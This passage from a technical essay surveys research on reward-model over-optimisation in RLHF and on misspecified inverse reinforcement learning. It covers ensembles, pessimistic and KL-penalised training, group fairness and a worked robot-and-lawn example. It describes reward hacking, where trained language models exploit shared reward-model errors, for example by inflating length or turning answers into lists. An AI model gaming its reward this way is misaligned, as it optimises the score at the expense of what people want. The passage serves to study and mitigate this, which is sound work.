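Gao and colleagues had no clear law for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can beat the original one by more than

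σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log m), and a response that nobody compared has only average expected reward. The bound suggests increasing K only as fast as log(pM), so collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise K by just 2.3 units of KL divergence. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 600 comparisons takes about 130 billion comparisons.

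To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. A curve in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noiseless labels and 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They also used the gold model to find the best stopping point, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

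The independence assumption is the theory's main simplification. In practice, a reward model generalises from compared responses to others, and how well it does so depends on the hidden selection rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, therefore treats reward hacking as a consequence of distribution shift. A reward model can predict judgements well on the responses it was trained on and still be unreliable on those that optimisation produces.

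In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models differing only in their random seeds can have similar accuracy on held-out data yet prefer different responses. They pretrained five versions of a language model at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a language model by reinforcement learning against one reward model increased the disagreement among the reward models. Christian and colleagues have since shown that some of the disagreement between reward models varies systematically with the family of the base model.

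Held-out accuracy is therefore a weak basis for choosing among reward models. It doesn't reliably predict training speed either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model tends to produce, even if those scores rank the responses accurately.

### Averages, minimums and penalties

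A developer who trains several reward models can combine their scores, which puts some of the earlier selection rules into practice. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three combinations of k scores R₁, …, R_k for the same response:

- the mean, (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- the minimum, min Rᵢ
- the mean minus c times the variance of the scores

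Taking the mean of the ensemble's rewards is the average-reward rule with equal weight on each member. Taking the minimum is a form of the worst-case rule, and the variance penalty lies between the two.

Suppose people have compared only A with N, and three reward models all have a = 1 but started with b at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. All three score A at 1, but they score C at 0.5, 2 and 3.5.

| Combination | Score of A | Score of C | Choice |
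|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 | C |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1 | 1.25 | C |
| Mean minus variance | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.5 | A |

The constant C(x) matters here too. If the first model added 10 to all its scores, it would rank the options as before, but its scores would never be the lowest of the three. The minimum for C would then be 2, from the other two models, so the robot would pick C and the first model's warning against it would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

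Coste and colleagues tested three combinations, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller proxies. With best-of-n, all three raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single model. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the improvement reached about 75 per cent. With those wrong labels, using the mean still led to over-optimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

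Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements and got less encouraging results. With a single large reward model, their summaries beat those of the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 87.3 per cent with the mean of five reward models from one pretraining run and 90 per cent with the mean of five from different runs. Taking the minimum generally worked less well than the other ways of combining the models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors.

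Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three combinations from one formula. An adversary may change how much weight each score gets but pays τ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original ones. The worst case is

−τ · log[(1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/τ)]

The formula approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ shrinks towards zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. In the example, the robot switches from C to A when τ falls below about 0.47 under the exact formula, but below 0.75 under the variance version. At τ = 0.4, the variance version gives C a score of 0.13, which is lower than the score from any of the three models.

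Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate finer details of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent. Their paper contains no experiments, and the designer still has to choose τ. They suggest setting it equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF, but acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal.

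The minimum over an ensemble treats each response separately, so different members can supply the worst score for different responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, instead look for the single reward that is worst for the whole policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood and build a confidence region around them. The lowest value of a policy over that region is

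θ̂ · (φ − v) − f · ‖(Σ + εI)^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖

where φ lists the average features of the policy's responses and v is a reference point. The matrix Σ records which feature differences the comparisons covered. The number f sets the size of the region, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. The second term is a penalty, which is large for policies whose features differ from v in directions that people rarely compared.

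For the robot, suppose v is set to the features of N and people again compare only A with N. As comparisons accumulate, the penalty on A shrinks towards zero, but the penalty on C levels off above zero because no comparison involved crossings. The worst-case rule again needs a sensible zero point, which here is v. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data, since a poor choice can make the penalty enormous even for well-tested responses.

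Pessimism is provably essential in some problems. In one with four options, the policy that maximises the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, however many comparisons people make. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best policy well, and the exact method doesn't carry over directly to a neural network whose features change during training.

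### When every member makes the same mistake

An ensemble protects only against errors its members do not share. Suppose all three of the robot's reward models started with b at 0.2. They then all score C at 2.6, so the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all choose C. If the true reward is (1, −1), C is worth −1. Adding more models with the same starting point wouldn't help, because the true reward lies outside the range the ensemble covers.

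Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models trained against an ensemble of reward models exaggerated features that all the reward models scored highly. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

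Reward models trained with different random seeds still learn from the same comparisons, with the same architecture and similar pretraining text. They may therefore all extend the same pattern in the same way on inputs far from the training data. For instance, if people slightly prefer longer summaries, every model may give very long ones a high score, and this agreement would show only that the models learned the same pattern.

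One remedy is to penalise unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features. Large prediction errors mark a response as unfamiliar, and best-of-n selection lowers its score. The penalty made selection more resistant to reward hacking. A version that didn't use the reward model's features generally did no better than the reward model alone. Penalising unfamiliarity also lowers the scores of good responses that are new, just as the worst-case rule kept the robot away from both lava and gold.

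Another approach is to try to remove the shared error from the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from a small number of non-negative factors to suppress misleading cues such as length and style. They report substantially less over-optimisation and better performance under distribution shift. The method favours rewards that depend on few factors, so it is also a selection rule.

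### Staying close to the original model

Most RLHF systems also penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They maximise

(average score) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ). By the duality behind maximum entropy, this policy is also robust to a limited set of changes in the reward.

Unlike an ensemble, the penalty can limit the damage from an error that all the reward models share. Suppose the robot's original policy picks A 99 per cent of the time and C 1 per cent, and every reward model scores A at 1 and wrongly scores C at 2.6. The trained robot picks C 5 per cent of the time with a strong penalty (λ = 1) and 97 per cent of the time with a weaker one (λ = 0.2). A strong penalty also keeps the robot from picking C when C is actually the better option, and the robot then misses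 most of the gain.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on other training settings. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation with a single reward model, which considerably reduced performance. When they used an ensemble and either took the minimum reward or penalised variance, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of performance.

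The two methods work well together because the ensemble lowers the score of responses on which its members disagree, while the KL penalty limits movement towards any response that was originally rare. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty as an approximate form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy where the data provide evidence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) counters that the penalty also restricts what the language model can learn, which can reduce its final performance.

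### Groups with different preferences

So far, the rewards have been rival guesses about a single true one. When people disagree, several rewards can all be true, each for a different group. Max-min methods fit a reward r_g to each group g and choose the policy that does best for the worst-off group:

max over π of [min over g of E[r_g(x,y)]] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term has the form of the worst-case rule, but it takes the minimum over groups that disagree rather than over rival guesses about the true reward. Further questions can show which guess is true, so that the designer no longer has to allow for the others, but they can only describe a disagreement between groups more precisely.

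Suppose half the residents of the robot's neighbourhood have the reward (1, 1) and half have (1, −1). Option A is worth 1 to everyone, while C is worth 5 to the first group and −1 to the second. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy always picks A. A robot that maximises the average reward picks C, which is worth 2 on average. Minimax regret picks C two-thirds of the time, which leaves each group 4/3 short of its best option on average. If 99 per cent of residents were in the first group, the max-min policy would still pick A, so a very small group can determine that policy. Maximising the average would still pick C, by a wider margin.

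Ordinary training pools the comparisons without representing the groups. If half the residents always choose C over A and the other half always choose A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A and C equal scores, as if everyone were indifferent. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging contradictory judgements this way leaves it uncertain what reward models should optimise and creates misleading patterns that a language model can exploit.

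Separate rewards bring back the problem of zero points and units. Comparisons within a group don't determine the constant C(x). If the second group's scores were all 10 higher, the first group would always be the worst off and the max-min policy would pick C. Measuring each group's gain over a shared reference, such as N, fixes the zero point but not the unit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a group whose members answer more consistently gets larger score differences, even if they care no more about the outcome. The comparisons don't determine how to weigh one group's gains against another's, so the designer has to decide.

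Personalisation avoids the compromise when the system knows whose preferences apply and can respond to each person differently. A chatbot can often do this, but a robot cannot when it crosses a lawn that both groups share.

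## When the true reward is not among those considered

Neither an ensemble nor a feasible set protects against an error that all its members share. Every exploitability and safety margin calculated so far assumes that the true reward lies in the set. Suppose the lawns are newly sown and each crossing is worth −3, below the assumed limit of −1. C is then worth 2a − 9. If parcels are worth nothing, C earns −9 while doing nothing earns 0, so C's worst regret rises from 3 to 9. A is the demonstrated behaviour, so it still loses nothing relative to that behaviour.

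### How the true reward gets left out

In the lawn example, the designer set a bound too tightly. They can't detect the mistake from the training data, because demonstrators with rewards (1, −3) and (1, −1) both pick A.

A missing feature is just as hard to detect. Suppose C also passes a playground, which matters to the designer but has no weight in the model. No training option passes the playground, so the two weights fit the demonstrations perfectly. C's true worth is 2a + 3b plus the value of passing the playground, so knowing a and b is not enough to put a lower bound on it.

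The behavioural model can also be wrong. Suppose a softmax demonstrator with λ = 1 has reward weights of 1 for a parcel and −3 for a crossing, but presses the button for B by mistake three times in ten when aiming for A. The recorded choices are 50 per cent A, 23 per cent B and 27 per cent N. A learner that treats the slips as softmax choices infers weights of 0.64 for a parcel and −0.14 for a crossing. Under these weights, C is worth 0.85 and A 0.64, so the robot picks C, which has a true reward of −7.

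Real demonstrators depart from the standard models in many ways. Skalse lists evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically and dislike risk, whereas most IRL methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk. The learner may also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If the demonstrator chose A without knowing that B was available, the learner can't infer from that choice how A compares with B.

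### Which wrong models do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. In their framework, the learner assumes a model f, while the demonstrator actually follows a model g. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward r_h that satisfies

f(r_h) = g(r*)

where r* is the true reward. The model f tolerates g if every such r_h agrees with r*. Agreement can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate also require that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that f leads to the right answer when it is correct.

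| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong λ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | includes a wrong λ; no simple description of the rest | a wrong λ only |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much more tolerant than exact optimality if the designer only needs the right policy in the training environment. The demonstrator with the slipping hand meets its condition because A is still the most frequent choice, so the inferred weights correctly make A the best training option. The weights fail in deployment because C's value depends on how much worse B is than N, and the slips distort the estimate of that difference.

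None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same when the reward changes in ways that don't affect the ranking of policies. For the discount factor, they also require that the agent's actions affect which state it reaches next. They leave open what happens if the assumed values are nearly right, but presume that the learned reward would then be similar to the true one.

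### How small errors grow

Two years later they showed that it need not be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors with a distance called STARC, which compares how two rewards rank policies. To calculate it:

1. Replace each reward by the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average.
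2. Rescale both results to length 1, unless they are zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between them.

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. In the environment used for the calculation, a small distance also guarantees a small regret, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

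The theorem about the discount factor covers every behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping, including all three standard ones. If actions affect transitions, no such model can guarantee an error below 0.5 when the discount factor is wrong, however slightly. A second theorem gives the same result for wrong transition probabilities. It applies to models that are unaffected by how reward is divided among the possible next states, as long as the average stays the same.

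The hall with two rooms shows how a small error in the discount factor can change which action is best. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator's is 0.89, and the learned reward includes a potential of 200 in room L. Going left adds 0.9 × 200 = 180, and leaving L one step later subtracts 200. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, so the learner can't tell this reward from the true one. At 0.89, the later subtraction is worth only 178, so going left and back gains 2, which is more than the 1 for going right.

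Skalse and Abate illustrate a wrong assumption about transitions with a grid that wraps around at its edges. The demonstrator's moves are slippery, so "right" leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, but the learner assumes that every move goes straight. One reward function could give +1 for any movement to the right. Another could give −1 for going straight right and +2 for either diagonal. With slippery moves, both average +1 for the action "right". If moves go straight, the first gives +1 for that action and the second gives −1.

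A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. A behavioural model can withstand such errors only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model, including both softmax models, meets this condition if the candidate rewards include all those of some fixed length and the measure of distance between policies behaves much like Euclidean distance. For example, in the robot's training environment with λ = 1, the rewards (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) rank all policies in opposite orders, but a demonstrator picks A 33.7 per cent of the time under one and 33.0 per cent under the other.

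These theorems show what can happen for some learner and some true reward, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate concede that nearly indifferent demonstrators are unlikely. A selection rule can also avoid some of the bad pairs. For example, an L1 penalty would not choose a reward that contains a potential of 200 when a much smaller one fits. If the designer limits every reward to between −10 and 10, the potential in room L can't exceed 10, so the error in the trip's value is at most 0.1. The learned reward then reverses the demonstrator's choice only if the true preference was weaker than 0.1. Such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them; otherwise, it is again not among the rewards considered.

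Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Skalse reports that Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate one reduces them.

### Preferences or irrationality?

A designer who doesn't trust any behavioural model might try to infer the model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", any rule that turns rewards into policies. For every reward and every policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

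The regret can then be large whatever the agent does. A policy's regrets under a reward and under its negative add up to the gap in value between the best and worst policies, so one of them must be at least half that gap. If the robot learned nothing from the demonstrations, a and b could be any numbers between −1 and 1. The largest regret of any option would be 5, and the best mixture, which picks C with probability 3/8 and A otherwise, would have an exploitability of 2.5.

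Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They point to three explanations that are nearly as short as any can be:

- The person follows a fixed policy and has a reward of zero.
- The person greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do.
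- The person greedily minimises the negative of that reward.

A program can reconstruct the policy from any explanation of the behaviour by running the planner on the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy, and each of these three adds only a few instructions to it. The proof assumes a programming language that can express such steps briefly. The reward in the second explanation is also the average reward that Lazzati and Metelli derived for an exactly optimal demonstrator who visits every state.

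Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a person who pursues their goals from one who wants the opposite and always fails.

The rest of the argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the explanation people would find reasonable to be noticeably longer than the shortest one, because it has to record which choices count as biases and how strong each bias is. People's judgements about biases vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

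Critics have replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist could also explain the history of the universe by "laws" that merely list every event, or by laws with a pointless double negation. The critics also note that a reasonable explanation may be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because a complicated mind may have no shorter description.

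These replies weaken the conjecture but do little to help a designer. A physicist who only wants predictions can ignore how a theory divides laws from initial conditions, but a robot needs the reward separately to act on it. Even if the reasonable explanation is the shortest, its reversed twin may be only a few bits longer. The standard simplicity prior halves the weight for each extra bit, so a twin two bits longer would get a quarter as much weight as the reasonable explanation, which is far too much when following the twin would mean doing the opposite.

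Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable mistake, and that these can't come from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. In Syed and Schapire's method, the designer supplies a simple one by declaring that more collisions are never better, which excludes the reversed reward.

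### Sets that allow imperfect demonstrators

One such assumption is a limit on how badly the demonstrator performs. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define the feasible set for a suboptimal demonstrator as all rewards r that satisfy

L ≤ [max over π of J(π, r)] − J(πE, r) ≤ U

The designer chooses L and U. Setting both to zero gives the usual set of fitting rewards for an exactly optimal demonstrator, and setting only L to zero gives an earlier definition by Poiani and colleagues. Choosing a positive L means assuming that the demonstrator made mistakes. The set may then not be convex, so the average of the fitting rewards may not itself fit.

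For the robot, setting L = 0 and U = 0.5 relaxes the conditions to a ≥ −0.5 and b ≤ a + 0.5. The exploitability of C rises from 3 to 4, the same as A's. The minimax-regret mixture picks C 47 per cent of the time instead of 57, and its exploitability rises from 1.71 to 2.13. This allowance doesn't help with the lawns, because A is exactly optimal in training when a crossing is worth −3. It is also too small for the demonstrator with the slipping hand, who falls 1.18 short of the best return.

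Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set of rewards accurately can require observing the demonstrator at least once in every state, even when the reward and the transitions are linear in known features. In their proof, the reward is a single weight θ on one action, and the demonstrator takes that action in every state or in all states but one. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, a single exception shrinks the feasible set from all weights between 0 and 1 to just θ = 0, and a learner can't rule out an exception without checking every state.

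Their alternative, reward compatibility, measures how well a reward fits the demonstrated behaviour, rather than only whether it fits. A reward's incompatibility is the regret of the demonstrated behaviour under that reward, so 0 means a perfect fit. In the proof's example with S equally likely states, a single exception raises the incompatibility of a positive θ from 0 to only θ/S.

In one example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Two candidate rewards both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. The feasible set excludes both because they rank the cake above the muffin, but the first has an incompatibility of only 0.01, while the second has an incompatibility of 1.

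The CATY-IRL algorithm checks, one reward at a time, whether the reward's incompatibility is within a chosen limit. With linear rewards and transitions, the amount of data it needs to estimate the transitions grows with the square of the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. The same bound holds for optimal and suboptimal demonstrators. A version that works from a fixed dataset handles only problems with a modest number of states.

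Compatibility alone doesn't select a reward. Suppose the demonstrator picks A eight times in ten and B by mistake the other two. If the reward for A is 1, the incompatibility is 0 when B also gets 1, 0.2 when B gets 0, and 0.4 when B gets −1. The first of these rewards, which treats the mistakes as intended, ranks highest, tied with the zero reward. Scaling down a reward can also make it more compatible, so a designer has to fix the scale first.

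Kim and colleagues (2026), who study imperfect demonstrators, fix the scale by requiring each reward function's values to be non-negative and sum to one. A reward is in their feasible set if it meets the condition from *Reward Compatibility* for every demonstrator, with L set to zero and a separate upper limit U for each. Adding a demonstrator can therefore only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. They measure success by the largest regret that the truly optimal policy has under any reward in the set. They prove that this regret is at most the distance from that policy's occupancy measure to a weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, plus the average of the demonstrators' upper limits with the same weights.

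A second theorem does not require a nearly optimal demonstrator. It guarantees a largest regret of at most δ if the demonstrators' limits exclude every bad reward, meaning one under which the truly optimal policy falls more than δ short. One way to show that a bad reward is excluded is to compare it with a reward that makes the truly optimal policy best and leaves some demonstrator within δ of its limit. If the truly optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator is larger under the bad reward, the demonstrator exceeds its limit under the bad reward, so that reward is excluded.

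In one grid experiment, each new demonstrator knew more shortcuts than the last. As demonstrators were added, the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with a fall from 0.594 to 0.330 for a maximum-entropy method. Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge chains of arithmetic tool calls, using five demonstrators who each used only one tool correctly. The model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

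The guarantees assume that the declared limits do not exclude any target reward. Loose limits leave too many rewards in the set, while tight ones may remove the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild limits and lowering them gradually while checking performance on other data. The set is never empty, because a constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so the designer cannot rely on an empty set to detect a mistake.

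### Which guarantees bend and which break

Exploitability gets worse in proportion to how far the true reward lies outside the set. Let r be a reward in the set and r* = r + Δ the true one. Because returns are linear in the reward,

Regret(π, r*) ≤ Regret(π, r) + max over π′ of [J(π′, Δ) − J(π, Δ)]

For the lawns, r is (0, −1) and Δ is (0, −2). C makes three crossings, so its last term is 6, which accounts for the rise from 3 to 9. For A, the last term is 0. If no entry of the reward is off by more than η, the last term is at most 2η/(1 − γ). This bound grows in proportion to η, but the growth is steep in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in each entry can add 2 to the regret.

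Guarantees that depend on an exact fit can fail abruptly. If the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, even one mistaken choice of B in a million leaves only (1, 1) and scaled-down copies of it in the feasible set. C then appears to have no regret, but if the true reward is (1, −3), choosing C loses 8.

Copying the demonstrated behaviour exactly has the strongest guarantee, because its safety margin stays at zero even under rewards with features nobody considered. Matching only the feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng do, keeps this guarantee if a weight lies outside its limits, but not if a feature is missing.

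The obvious fix is to enlarge the set of reward functions considered. The table compares the rules before and after the designer lowers the limit on b from −1 to −3.

| Rule | Original choice | Exploitability, original set | Exploitability, larger set | Choice using the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safety margin | A | 4 | 4 | A |
| Minimax regret, single option | C | 3 | 9 | A |
| Minimax regret, mixture | C with probability 4/7 | 1.71 | 5.14 | C with probability 4/13 |
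| Average over the polygon | A | 4 | 4 | A |
| Smallest Euclidean error | C | 3 | 9 | A |
| Maximum margin with a small L1 penalty | C | 3 | 9 | C |

With the larger set, the best mixture has an exploitability of 2.77. The extra caution is a disadvantage if the original limits were right. Under (1, 1), the mixture's regret rises from 1.71 to 2.77, and the regret of a robot that must pick one option rises from 0 to 4.

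If the designer lowers the limit further, to −K, the mixture picks C with probability 4/(4 + 3K). As K grows, the mixture's exploitability approaches 4 but never exceeds it, because A's largest regret doesn't depend on how harmful crossings might be. When there is no safe fallback, a worst-case rule's exploitability has no such bound.

The average changes because lowering the limit to −3 adds an area of 2 to a polygon of area 1.5, so rewards that the designer had ruled out now carry 57 per cent of the weight. The average value of a crossing falls from −0.22 to −1.24, and A's lead over C grows from 0.11 to 3.19, although the demonstrator has done nothing new.

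Adding the true reward to the set doesn't always improve a choice based on the average. Under the prior that makes A, B and N equally likely, each rejected option could be worth at most 1 less than the best one. Raising that limit to 4 brings the true reward, (1, −3), into the set, but also enlarges the set equally in all directions. The average moves from (1/2, 0) to (2, 0), so the robot still picks C and loses 8.
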